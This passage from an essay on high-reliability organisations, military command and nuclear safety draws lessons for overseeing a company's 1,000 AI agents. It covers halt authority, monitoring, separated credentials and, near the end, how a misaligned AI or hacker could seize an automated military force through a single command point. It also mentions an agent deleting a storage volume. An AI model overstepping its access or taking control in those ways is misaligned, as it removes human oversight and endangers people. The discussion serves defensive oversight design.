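During a fire on the flight deck, people go to duties they have practised many times, without negotiating. In a later list of findings, Roberts merged this pattern with the high-tempo one and described decisions as moving to experts in both. For an opaque system it is better to keep the two patterns separate, because moving a decision to an expert works only if an expert is available. A drill relies instead on decisions that somebody made earlier, with time to think, though it covers only emergencies that somebody imagined.

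Other observations from the carriers agree with La Porte and Consolini's account. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations* found that decision processes changed often and that men at the lowest levels could make important decisions. A senior officer told Rochlin and colleagues that the different ways of organising were like "overlays" on the formal structure, and many officers changed roles several times a day.

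Formal rank mattered even when people were ignoring it. Rochlin and colleagues call it "the lubricant that makes the informal processes work". Ranks were stable and promotion followed known rules, so an officer gained little by withholding information or undermining a colleague. Officers of the same rank competed for good ratings, but they all suffered if the unit did badly. The model by Alonso and colleagues also implies that people who have a stake in one another's results can coordinate without a central decision.

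Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019), in *HRO and RE*, summarise the Berkeley group's disagreement with Perrow. Perrow thought that a complex, tightly coupled system needs central and local control at once and can't have both. The Berkeley group replied that a capable organisation uses whichever one conditions require. This is only a partial answer, since Perrow's hardest cases need both at the same moment. People also have to recognise which kind of control the situation requires. On an aircraft carrier that is easy, because everybody can see that aircraft are landing. The operators at Three Mile Island thought they had a familiar problem with too much water, and they had no signal that they should hand over to somebody with a fresh view.

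### Stopping the flight deck

Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has the duty, as well as the right, to suspend flight operations immediately when circumstances require it, without asking a superior. Officers may review and even criticise the decision afterwards, but they don't punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability* mentions a sailor who received a commendation for reporting a lost tool, even though the report grounded all the aircraft.

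Stop authority works much better when the people who use it are protected from punishment. Ten people who each independently notice a fifth of the bad actions let about 11% through if they always speak up, but about 35% (0.9¹⁰) if fear keeps each of them silent half the time. The company with 1,000 AI agents could give every team member a halt button and still get the higher rate if people who halt an agent by mistake have to explain the delay to an angry manager.

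The right to stop operations didn't cover the whole ship. The navigation bridge worked under more formal and traditional rules, although Roberts thought a similar right would help there too. *Enterprise*, one of the two carriers the group studied, ran aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego during the years of the project. Rochlin and colleagues suggest that a difficult exercise, which combined elements of what were usually two separate exercises, may have been partly to blame. They don't say whether anybody on the bridge saw the danger and kept quiet, so we can't tell whether a right to stop would have prevented the grounding. Still, the accident shows that a ship with an excellent record on its flight deck can have a serious accident elsewhere. Roberts concedes that the group studied only parts of larger organisations and may therefore have solved the wrong problem.

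### Central premises and local action

An organisation that lets junior people make important decisions needs a way to keep those decisions consistent. Weick argued in 1987 that it can centralise the premises of decisions, meaning the aims and assumptions people reason from, and leave the decisions to people on the spot. It does this through training, shared habits and stories about past accidents. A sailor who has absorbed the captain's priorities will usually stop a landing for the reasons the captain would have given, so the captain keeps some control over the decision without being consulted.

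*Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), a summary of Weick's article by the American health agency AHRQ on its PSNet site, says he also argued that as technology becomes more complex, people have to become more complex to match it, by communicating better and delegating sensibly. This is close to Ashby's law of requisite variety, with the staff's range of interpretations taking the place of the controller's range of responses. Weick, with Vogus and Sutcliffe, later made safety-relevant premises a central part of their account of safety in health care, *Doing No Harm*.

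When people share the same premises, one false assumption can mislead them all. Fischhoff and Johnson warned about such intellectual common-mode failures. The carriers had some protection because people kept arriving from other ships. New officers brought new ideas, old chiefs defended tradition, and together they kept questioning even standard procedures. Rochlin and colleagues credit the Navy's high turnover with much of its effectiveness for this reason, although they also found that the turnover was tiring and caused some useful innovations to be lost. Their explanation is plausible, but they had no carrier with a stable crew for comparison.

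In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld turned the field observations into five principles, which they said produce "collective mindfulness". As the Field Guide summarises them:

- Preoccupation with failure means treating any lapse or near miss as a sign of the health of the whole system, and distrusting long success because it makes people complacent.
- Reluctance to simplify means keeping people with different views, who double-check each other instead of deferring.
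- Sensitivity to operations means maintaining a shared picture of what is happening at this moment.
- Commitment to resilience means being able to contain surprises that nobody prevented, often through informal groups that form around a problem and then dissolve.
- Deference to expertise means letting a decision move to whoever has the relevant knowledge, whatever their rank.

The 1999 paper called the last one "underspecification of structures", and Weick and Sutcliffe gave it the better-known name later.

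The principles can be hard to apply. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a set of notes from the Finnish transport agency, says that people in these organisations "assume that each day will be a bad day", but that this state of mind is hard to sustain. The first principle also makes progress difficult to measure. The 1999 paper cites a study in which better-led nursing units reported more errors because their staff were more open about them. A manager who saw only the number of reports might have punished the better units. In *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe*, Soule, who worked in carrier propulsion and nuclear maintenance, asks whether the principles are too few or too general. He points out that the researchers who inspired them had watched flight decks but not the ships' propulsion plants.

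### Did these organisations know too much?

La Porte and Consolini wrote that the organisations they studied made decisions with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", and that staff feared being lulled into thinking they had prepared for everything. Dulac and colleagues base their main objection on this passage. They argue that if the staff had nearly full knowledge, the systems were not interactively complex in Perrow's sense, so the organisations' good records don't contradict him.

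Dulac and colleagues also argue that the systems were not tightly coupled. In their account, air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it by dividing the airspace into sectors, limiting what passes between them, reserving some airspace for particular kinds of flying, and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Carriers also had slack, at least in peacetime, when the researchers observed them. Crews could delay or divert aircraft, or cancel flying in bad weather. On this view, the Berkeley studies support Perrow because they found that relatively simple, loosely coupled systems can be safe.

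The objection applies to local authority as well. Low-ranking sailors could use their authority only to abort a landing, and the conditions for doing so were fairly simple. La Porte and Consolini also reported that anybody who noticed a problem "owned" it until they solved it or somebody more able took it over. Dulac and colleagues think this worked only because the system was loosely coupled. In a tightly coupled system, a person who fixes a local problem alone may disrupt something elsewhere.

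Dulac and colleagues also argue that the definition of a high-reliability organisation excludes almost no organisation. In 1990 Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. But many hazardous activities could go wrong at any second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so an organisation could kill somebody every day and still meet this definition. Dulac and colleagues would instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period.

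Another criticism is that the Berkeley group treated reliability and safety as the same thing. An operator who breaks a bad rule and prevents an accident is acting safely but not reliably. An aircraft carrier could become safer by landing planes only in perfect weather with its best pilots, but it would then be much worse at preparing for war.

Dulac and colleagues contrast the carriers with the space shuttle. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank at launch, and still did not fully understand why. The shuttle had over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, though some had backups, and more than 3,000 waivers that let it fly with potential problems unresolved. If NASA had waited for the knowledge that carrier crews had, it would never have launched the shuttle. Dulac and colleagues call the shuttle an extreme case but think most high-technology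 systems have some uncertainty of this kind.

### The defenders' answer

Some of the objection concerns cases that the Berkeley group never meant to cover. Bourrier says the group never considered NASA a high-reliability organisation. In her account, the original idea applied only where society insists on operations without failure. Consultants and managers later turned the label into a badge of excellence. Rochlin worried about the name from early on and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better.

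Rochlin also gave a stricter definition in 1993, which Roberts offers as an answer to critics. It has six conditions:

- the organisation must stay highly reliable or safe to be allowed to continue
- it must also perform well enough to satisfy the public or its customers
- it cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more output
- it avoids learning its main task by trial and error, since the first error might be the last trial
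- it must manage complex technology in real time and keep enough flexibility to deal with events it can foresee only in outline
- people will notice and criticise any decline in safety or service almost immediately

Rochlin's definition excludes most organisations, so it avoids the objection that every organisation qualifies. But it mainly describes what society demands of an organisation and how the organisation tries to respond. A nuclear plant could meet all six conditions and still melt down. Anyone who adopts the definition still has to show separately that such organisations have few accidents.

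The carriers also fit the critics' description less well than air traffic control does. The two sides largely agree about air traffic control, since Rochlin and colleagues write that controllers keep a wide safety margin by holding aircraft five miles apart. On the carriers, they found a crew that loaded the deck with as many aircraft and spare parts as possible, although carrying fewer would have made the work much less dangerous. Dulac and colleagues say that peacetime carriers had no conflict between safety and other goals, which is hard to reconcile with the daily arguments over flight time, training and maintenance that Rochlin and colleagues observed. Dulac and colleagues also cite the grounding of *Enterprise* as evidence of the effects of combat, but it happened during an exercise.

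"Nearly full knowledge" also referred to technical matters. The crew knew how a cable or a catapult worked, but nobody knew how all the ship's tasks fitted together, so Dulac and colleagues go too far in calling this "perfect knowledge". The Berkeley studies are therefore some evidence that people can run an organisation none of them fully understands, provided each understands their own part and the parts next to it. They are much weaker evidence about technology that nobody understands.

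Another reply is that coupling and complexity change with the situation, as Weick argued in writing about the 1977 runway collision of two airliners in Tenerife. In air traffic, for example, if one aircraft is catching up with another at 60 knots, a gap of five nautical miles leaves five minutes to act. If they are flying straight at each other at 480 knots each, the same gap leaves less than twenty seconds, so controllers normally put opposing traffic at different heights. The 1999 paper went further, claiming that mindful people loosen tight coupling and make complexity easier to understand. If so, the crew partly created the slack that Dulac and colleagues found on the carriers.

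This is partly true, but it can make the argument impossible to test. If every well-run system counts as loosely coupled because it is well run, no safe system can be a counterexample to Perrow. Haavik and colleagues report that the debate between the two schools ended in deadlock, and suggest that the two sides may have been discussing different types of organisation. La Porte preferred to see the Berkeley work as a continuation of Perrow's, but Perrow rejected the idea.

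The defenders' best case may be Diablo Canyon, because Perrow's theory began with a nuclear plant. Dulac and colleagues leave Diablo Canyon out of their list of the systems studied. One plant's record can't settle the matter, because a plant with a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year would have a 97% chance of running for thirty years without one, whether or not it had good habits. Bourrier compared how people worked at four nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon, but not how many accidents they had. She found that workers often departed informally from the rules at some plants and seldom at others, and traced the difference to how each plant was organised.

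The defenders have no good answer to criticism of how cases are chosen. Roberts admits that in most of this research, researchers first identify organisations that seem highly reliable and then look for what they have in common. If less safe navies also held constant arguments and let sailors stop landings, those habits would not explain the American record. Accident investigators have the same problem in reverse, since they start with failures. Diane Vaughan, who had written a well-known book on the *Challenger* launch, later made air traffic control her "negative case" (Vaughan 2023, *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*). Studying a failure and a success in the same way is an improvement, but a space agency and an air traffic system differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of authority.

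Perrow also accused the researchers of getting too close to the people they studied. Bourrier replies that fieldwork was the only way to learn how people adjust to changing conditions every day, and that the group was not there to give advice. The 1987 article gives the accusation some support, because Rochlin and colleagues published it in the Navy's own journal, thanked the Navy as their "gracious host", and argued that first-line carriers needed a certain minimum budget. This closeness is a reason to trust what they saw on deck more than their explanation of why it worked.

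### When nobody has the knowledge

Some of the carriers' methods would work for people who don't understand their system. Promising not to punish mistaken stops requires no technical knowledge, although the stop itself must be safe, and physical separation requires little. A different team set each of the four arresting-gear engines in its own compartment, so only a wrong order from the tower, not one team's mistake, could affect them all. The company could similarly keep its logs, its agents' credentials and its halt command on separate systems, so that one fault could not disable them all. It would then have to look for anything those systems still shared, as the Navy did when it added extra checks in the tower.

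Listening for anything unusual is harder to copy. Experienced sailors could follow several channels at once because they knew how a normal landing sounded. If agents solve each task in a different way, their supervisors have no such routine to compare with. The company could create one by giving agents narrow jobs with a fixed order of steps and halting any agent that departs from it, but the agents would then lose much of the flexibility that made them useful. The company also couldn't afford to employ as many listeners. A carrier has about 6,000 people aboard, and up to a dozen may follow each landing. Assigning twelve people to each of 1,000 agents would take 12,000 people, so the company would have to reserve such close monitoring for rare and dangerous moments, such as a change to the production database.

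Deference to expertise helps least, because it assumes that somebody has the expertise. When nobody can explain what an agent did, moving the decision from the safety office to the team gives it to people who are also guessing. The team may still know more about what the agent could damage, which is a good reason to let it decide what to protect first. The emergency pattern is more useful, provided that its trigger doesn't require a diagnosis. For example, the company could rehearse a response in which it cuts off all write access as soon as an agent uses a credential that nobody gave it, and looks for the explanation afterwards.

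The carriers' way of learning may be the most useful thing to copy. After a refit, a ship went through a long training period called a workup. The crew spent weeks handling single aircraft and many more weeks gradually increasing the number on deck, so they learned how the parts of their work affected one another before the deck was full. When the Navy shortened one ship's workup by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and Rochlin and colleagues judged that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. This was only one ship, and they gave no accident figures. But the company could do the same by running one agent, then five, then fifty on a copy of its database, and watching for interactions that appear only as the number grows.

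A workup still depends on what earlier crews learned. Rochlin and colleagues describe the US Navy's written guidelines as a "book of historical errors", and many of those errors must have done serious harm. In 1987 the Soviet Navy was fitting out a large carrier and had never run one. Rochlin and colleagues estimated that it would need several workups, each lasting perhaps two or three years, to come close to Western carriers, and that people would die along the way unless it was remarkably lucky. A company that changes its language model every few months would have to start learning again many times in that period.

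## Historical records of military and nuclear command

Commanders in war usually know too little, partly because the enemy is trying to keep them ignorant. Armies have tried both central and distributed command to deal with this, and their records go back much further than any field study. Nuclear archives show what happens when central authorities insist on keeping control.

### Two ways to manage with too little information

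In *Command in War* (1985), the historian Martin van Creveld describes the history of command as an endless search for certainty. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine, opens with his view that an organisation with less information than its task requires has only two conceivable options. It can increase its capacity to process information, or it can arrange itself and the task so that it needs less information.

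American commanders in Vietnam tried to process more information. Helicopters let senior officers watch a firefight from the air. A company commander might have his battalion commander circling overhead, the brigade commander above that, and the division commander higher still. All of them could question him by radio, and he had to answer while fighting. Reports from the whole country reached headquarters faster than its staff could make sense of them.

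Napoleon reduced the information he needed to command his army in 1806 by dividing it into corps. Each had its own infantry, cavalry, artillery and staff, so it could fight alone until others arrived. On 14 October he attacked a Prussian force at Jena, believing it to be the main army. The main army was more than ten miles away at Auerstedt, where a single corps under Marshal Davout defeated it despite being heavily outnumbered. Napoleon learned of the larger battle only afterwards. But his marshals' freedom also had a drawback, since Marshal Bernadotte's corps marched between the two battlefields and fought on neither.

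Van Creveld concluded that the most successful armies gave subordinate commanders a lot of latitude and didn't try to control everything from the top. He also found that inventions such as the telegraph, the radio and the helicopter brought commanders new limitations as well as new possibilities. The cases are suggestive, but they can't isolate the effect of command. Napoleon's troops had more recent experience of war than the Prussians, and the Americans had political problems in Vietnam that no command structure would have solved.

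The Gulf War of 1991 fits poorly with van Creveld's conclusion. Roman (1997), in *The Command or Control Dilemma*, argues that new information technology makes it tempting for armed forces to centralize control just when faster fighting calls for less of it. According to the paper's foreword, the American air plan was 5,000 pages long and took 72 hours to produce. An Air Force general complained, "We have hitched our jets to a hot air balloon." Yet the coalition won the air war easily despite this slow central planning, which does little harm when the enemy can't take advantage of the delay.

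Historians also classify the same commander differently, depending on which part of command they look at. Roman puts Napoleon with Frederick the Great as a model of centralised control, whereas The Strategy Bridge's *The Failed Thermostat* (2018) contrasts them, because Frederick centralised the execution of his plans and Napoleon decentralised it. Both descriptions of Napoleon are reasonable, since he planned the campaign himself but left much of the fighting to his marshals.

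A commander who delegates still has to find out what is happening. According to the Marine Corps chapter, people who see something themselves usually sense how reliable their impression is, but lose that sense when they hear about it second-hand. The chapter also warns that impressively displayed information seems especially reliable, which applies equally to a safety office's dashboard. Each level that passes on a report also delays and distorts it.

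One old remedy is the "directed telescope", a trusted officer or a sensor that observes selected events and reports directly to the commander. *Command and Control Theory* recommends using it to check the normal reports rather than replace them, and warns that misuse can damage subordinates' trust. In the company with 1,000 AI agents, the safety office could send an engineer to read one team's raw logs each week, choosing the team at random so that nobody takes the visit as an accusation.

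### Mission command

Many modern armies say they prefer mission command, in which superiors set the aim and subordinates choose the means. E-International Relations traces it to the Prussian-German doctrine of *Auftragstaktik*. An order might tell a unit to hold a bridge so that the enemy cannot cross the river tonight. If the unit finds the bridge already destroyed but a shallow crossing a mile upstream, it should guard the crossing without asking. A unit told only to hold the bridge would have to wait for new instructions or guard the destroyed bridge.

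Detailed command, the opposite approach, is hierarchical oversight through explicit orders that leave subordinates little room for initiative. *Command and Control Theory* describes it as suitable for procedural or technical tasks, but too slow for fluid situations and too dependent on communications that an enemy can cut. Mission command still works when communications fail because subordinates already know the purpose of the mission.

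However, it requires officers to have enough training in common to understand a short order in the same way, and subordinates to have the skill to choose a good method. Subordinates also have to trust that a superior won't punish a sensible decision that turns out badly, and the superior has to trust them enough not to interfere. This is close to Weick's idea of centralising the premises of decisions, and carries the same risk of shared mistakes.

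Mission command also relies on central support, because a battalion that can choose how to hold a trench still can't manufacture its own shells. Defence-in-Depth's *The Battle of the Somme and German Battle Management* (2016) describes how the Somme in 1916 was a battle of material on a scale that forced the German army to develop new methods of command. Supplying the front line with men was part of the problem.

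E-International Relations credits mission command with the German army's superiority early in the Second World War. The evidence for this is weaker than the doctrine's reputation suggests, because the Germans also had surprise and concentrated armour, and the same army lost the war. Armies that praise the doctrine don't always follow it. The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* describes a rival ambition to give the commander a "god's-eye view" and let him regulate every unit, much as a central computer might control the thermostats in every room of a building.

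The company could use mission command for its twenty human teams. Using it for the agents is riskier, because nobody knows whether an agent understands an aim the way its supervisor does. An experienced engineer given the PocketOS agent's task would have assumed that it didn't justify deleting a storage volume. Until the company has evidence that an agent shares such assumptions, it should state which actions are forbidden as well as the aim.

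### Weapons that must always and never fire

Nuclear commanders cannot give subordinates the freedom to act that Napoleon gave his, because the weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and must never go off otherwise. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, calls the features that serve these two purposes positive control and negative control, respectively. The purposes can conflict, since a lock that stops a rogue officer may also stop a loyal one whose capital has just been destroyed. This conflict illustrates the difference between reliability and safety, which Leveson and colleagues say both Perrow's side and the high-reliability researchers neglect.

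Two-person rules guard against a single rogue or deranged officer. In an American Minuteman missile control centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Each officer therefore holds a veto, despite being at the bottom of the hierarchy. This makes an unauthorised launch much harder, but a dead or unwilling officer can also block a genuine order, so the Air Force gave each squadron several control centres that could launch its missiles. The rule does little against a convincing false order, because both officers see the same message and have the same training.

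The United States began fitting coded locks, called permissive action links, to its nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. The locks gave a higher authority a veto, because neither a thief nor an officer guarding a weapon could arm it without a code held by that authority. They made unauthorized use harder, but they could also prevent an authorized launch if the code did not arrive in time. The US Navy did without such locks on its submarine missiles for most of the Cold War, because a submerged crew might be out of contact when it needed to fire. It instead required several crew members to act together to launch.

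Delegating launch authority in advance helps ensure that nuclear weapons can always be used when needed, but makes it harder to ensure that they are never used by mistake. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack came and they could not reach him in time. An enemy could then no longer prevent retaliation by killing the president, but more people could start a nuclear war by mistake. British prime ministers have instead written sealed letters for submarine commanders to open if the government is destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, which War on the Rocks describes as an automated system for launching a retaliatory strike. With such a system the leadership makes its decision in advance, as the designers of an automatic reactor shutdown do, but a false trigger would do far more harm than an unnecessary shutdown.

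### Sagan's search through the archives

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used American national security archives to find out how well these arrangements had worked. He tested normal accident theory against high-reliability theory by comparing what each predicted with the record. As *High reliability organizations* quotes him, he took the high-reliability researchers to believe that well-designed organisations can "compensate for well-known human frailties", not that people are perfectly rational.

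| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safety as a goal | Leaders can put it first | It competes with other goals |
| Backups | Several independent channels make the whole reliable | They add complexity and can hide faults |
| Authority | People close to a danger can act on it | The system needs central and local control at once |
| Learning | Organisations learn from accidents, near misses and simulations | Blame and self-interest distort the lessons |

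American nuclear forces were a hard test for Perrow's theory because they had money, strict discipline and constant training, and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan therefore looked for dangerous incidents that fell short of one, especially during crises, when many forces were on alert at once.

**The bear at Duluth.** Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, and pilots heard the signal to take off. Their fighters carried nuclear missiles for use against Soviet bombers. The pilots had heard that there would be no drills during the alert, so they assumed that war had begun. The aircraft were already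 moving when a call to Duluth revealed the mistake, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

A review of *The Limits of Safety* in the *AMMA Journal* exaggerates the danger by saying that a grizzly nearly caused an American nuclear strike on Cuba. The missiles involved were for shooting down aircraft. A more realistic fear was that a plane would crash or fire a nuclear missile at a friendly bomber.

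Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. Air defence headquarters passed on the warning, but nothing exploded. The operators had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for a real attack. The unit that normally told them about passing satellites was busy with other work because of the crisis, and overlapping radars that could have exposed the error were not operating.

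In both incidents, measures meant to make the country safer added to the confusion. The ban on drills made the false alarm at Volk Field more believable, and the crisis left the Moorestown operators without their usual information. But both times, someone learned the truth from a second source in time. Neither base could have started a nuclear war by itself, so several more mistakes would have been needed to cause one.

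### What backups can do

In a conference abstract also called *Limits of safety*, Sagan argues that adding redundant safety devices to highly complex organisations often produces hidden common-mode failures. An accident in Greenland shows how a backup can become a hazard. The United States kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule so that, if contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or its equipment had failed. On 21 January 1968 the cabin caught fire and the bomber crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

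An accidental nuclear explosion might have caused headquarters to lose contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment it detected the blast, just as a Soviet attack would have. The extra check could therefore have produced false evidence of the attack it was meant to confirm.

Designers of warning systems face the same choice that Sah and Stiglitz analysed for reviewers, between accepting either approval and requiring both. If either of two systems can trigger a response, a response to a real attack is more likely, which serves "always", but so is a response to a false alarm, which weakens "never". Requiring both systems to agree has the opposite effects.

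The psychologist James Reason observed that layers of defences protect many technologies against single failures but also make the system opaque to the people who control it. A fault in one layer may have no visible effect until the others fail as well. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, Sagan added that people may check less carefully when they know that others are also checking, and that managers may treat a new safety device as permission to run the system harder.

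The company still has reason to keep more than one copy of its database. A backup is most useful when it shares little with the original and can't do damage itself. A copy on disconnected storage meets both conditions much better than a second agent that can edit live records.

### Secrecy and failure to learn

In his abstract, Sagan also blames "parochial interests" for limiting what organisations learn from accidents. An officer who reports a near miss may harm his unit's reputation, and his superiors may prefer an explanation that doesn't require them to change their procedures. According to the *AMMA Journal*'s review, the book uses later events, such as the worldwide alert of October 1973, to judge whether the armed forces had learned from earlier errors. During that alert, mechanics repairing an alarm at a base in Michigan accidentally set off the whole system, and bomber crews ran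 to their aircraft and started the engines. In November 1979, a test tape again produced a false warning at air defence headquarters, this time of a massive Soviet attack.

These repetitions are decent evidence of a failure to learn, but they don't show that the forces learned nothing, because archives rarely record accidents that new procedures prevented.

Secrecy also limits what outsiders can find out. Eric Schlosser, who wrote a later book on nuclear accidents, used a freedom of information request to obtain 245 pages on incidents in the ten years to 1967. *USAF Nuclear Accidents prior to 1967*, a message to a system safety mailing list, reports finding no mention of one of Schlosser's incidents in Sagan's book. Any count of near misses from the archives is therefore likely to be too low.

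Sagan found more support for Perrow than he had expected. But Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes him as writing that the American forces had performed less successfully than people knew, but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected". He attributed the problems to the limits of organisations in general, not to incompetence. *On the Brink*, Sagan's review of Schlosser's book, argues that no sensible nuclear policy requires keeping more than a thousand weapons on hair-trigger alert. Taking weapons off high alert would loosen the coupling and give people more time to discover that a bear or a test tape had caused an alarm.

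### The high-reliability researchers reply

According to Bourrier, Sagan was the first to present the two theories as rivals, calling one optimistic and the other pessimistic. Todd La Porte rejected the contrast in his 1994 reply, *A Strawman Speaks Up*. The Berkeley group had described how a few organisations achieved unusually good records, and a handful of near misses would not refute that description. They would refute a promise that an organisation could avoid accidents for ever, but the group had not made one.

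The two sides also used different evidence. Sagan and Perrow worked mainly from documents, many written after something had gone wrong, whereas the Berkeley group watched people at work. The Volk Field alarm has a file because it went wrong, but routine fixes, such as a technician noticing and correcting a crossed wire, usually go unrecorded. An observer who spends a few weeks on a ship is unlikely to see an event that happens once in ten years, and officers may behave better with a visitor present. The archives can therefore correct the field studies but not replace them, since each method leaves out evidence that the other can provide.

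Nuclear command may also fall outside the high-reliability category. Rochlin's stricter definition requires that people notice and criticise any decline in safety almost immediately, and secrecy prevented that. If public scrutiny helps keep air traffic control safe, Sagan's findings show what can happen to a disciplined organisation without it. This matters to the company if it plans to keep its agents' near misses confidential.

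### When the subordinates are machines

Human subordinates sometimes save a command system from error by not doing what is expected of them. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer reported an American missile launch, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not alert his superiors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that he knew the system was new and untested, and had time to doubt it. The reactor manufacturer's staff did roughly the same thing before Three Mile Island when they failed to pass a warning up the chain, so independent judgement is valuable only if it is right often enough.

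As an order to take an island passes down a military hierarchy, it becomes many smaller orders to steer ships and prepare landing craft. Officers and soldiers mostly obey, but they can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is plainly illegal, so a corrupt order from the top doesn't automatically control everyone below. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that automation could remove this judgement from armed forces altogether.

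Drones are replacing the lowest level of the military hierarchy. The crew of one aircraft can direct several drones that never hesitate or refuse an order, and a lead drone can turn a broad order into tasks for a swarm. If armed forces keep replacing the next level up, they may end with one human at the top of a fully automated network. A foreign hacker, a leader planning a coup or a misaligned AI system (one that pursues aims its makers did not intend) could then control the whole force by controlling that one point. The danger grows well before all the other officers have been replaced, because a few people or machines are easier to compromise than a thousand.

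Independence matters even if AI commanders are as willing to refuse as people, because copies of one model, like correlated reviewers, may all make the same decision. Suppose a plotter needs at least eleven of twenty units, and each unit's commander has a 40% chance of obeying an illegal order. If the commanders decide independently, the plotter succeeds about 13% of the time. The chance rises to 40% if the commanders are copies of one model and all decide alike, and to 100% if they always obey.

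The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop*, by contrast, describes greater autonomy as spreading authority among designers, commanders and operators and making it less clear who caused an outcome. Both accounts can be true, because responsibility can become harder to trace while the power to redirect the whole force becomes more concentrated. A designer who can alter every machine's software is another possible single point of failure.

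Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command:

- *Integrity of command* ensures that the force acts only on genuine orders, through cryptographic checks and hardened communications.
- *Containment* limits how much of the force any one compromised part can reach, and avoids a weakness that all the parts share.
- *Soundness of command* checks the orders themselves, by requiring more than one party to commit the force or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

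Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, which both protect their control from hackers and faulty machines. But containment can also weaken their forces. According to the New Statesman's review of Lawrence Freedman's history of command, Saddam Hussein protected himself against a coup in ways that made his forces less effective in battle. Similarly, machines that cannot pass orders to one another would be harder to hijack but also harder to coordinate.

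Soundness is different because it constrains the commander, who usually has to agree to it. A leader may sincerely object that a second signature would cause a fatal delay, or that an enemy could trick the machines into refusing a lawful order. A leader planning a coup can raise the same objections as a pretext.

Nuclear history suggests that this resistance is strong. The two-person rule applies to the officers who turn the launch keys, but the American president can order a launch without anyone else's approval. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes a similar arrangement in China, where only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a launch. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American officer training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course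 and later discharged him.

In 2024, the United States and China said that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons (Keating, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, 2026). This position does not cover the conventional forces that worry Torges or other uses of AI in nuclear systems. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), AI is already being introduced into those systems without adequate safeguards.

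The company could become equally fragile if it replaced its twenty teams with orchestrators that all answered to one account in the safety office. Orchestrators are AI agents that assign work to other agents and collect or check their results. Giving each orchestrator separate credentials would help contain a failure. To guard against unsound orders, the company could require a second approval for any order affecting all 1,000 agents, from someone whom the head of the office can't dismiss. Orders to halt the agents should be exempt wherever halting is safe. The head might well resist the second approval, so the board would have to impose it, as civilian leaders imposed coded locks on nuclear weapons despite generals' fears that the locks would fail in a war.

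## Statistical comparisons and surveys of hazardous workplaces

Accident investigators and the Berkeley group both chose their cases by outcome. A statistical comparison instead takes many workplaces of the same kind, whatever their accident records, and checks whether a suspected cause is more common where there were more accidents. It can't easily show that the suspected cause produced the accidents, because workplaces that differ in one way usually differ in others too.

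Statistical comparisons of hazardous workplaces are scarce. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that there had been very few tests of Perrow's theory since his 1984 book.

### Refineries

Refineries suit this kind of test because there are many of them, they do similar work, and they have enough leaks and fires to count. *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Embedded Computer Systems* (Sammarco, 2003) describes how Frederick Wolf compared 36 refineries over the years 1992 to 1997.

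Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processing units joined by pipes, with points where operators monitor and control quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. He worked out how many states each quantity could be in and multiplied all these numbers together:

complexity index = Q₁ × Q₂ × Q₃ × …

Each Q is the number of possible states of one quantity at one point. Suppose a unit has three control points, and the flow and temperature at each can be low, normal or high. The unit has 3⁶ = 729 possible states, and two such units together have 729² = 531,441. Ashby called the logarithm of the index "variety", which is about 9.5 bits for one unit and about 19 for two.

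Wolf judged coupling by the type of manufacturing process. He classed continuous processes as tightly coupled because their steps follow a fixed order with little slack, and batch and semi-continuous processes as more loosely coupled because their timing and order are more flexible.

Refineries with both high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous materials, as Perrow's theory predicts. This is the most direct statistical support the theory has. But the index counts possible states, not unplanned interactions, so two units that never affect each other score the same as two that share a cooling supply. Bigger refineries nearly always score higher, and they also have more valves and joints that can leak. Unless a comparison allows for size, ordinary leaks could produce the same pattern.

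Wolf's outcome measure is also broader than Perrow's theory, which covers only system accidents. Wolf's figures include, for example, a release from a single corroded pipe. If the company with 1,000 AI agents wanted its own index, it would do better to count the credentials and databases its agents share than to count the agents.

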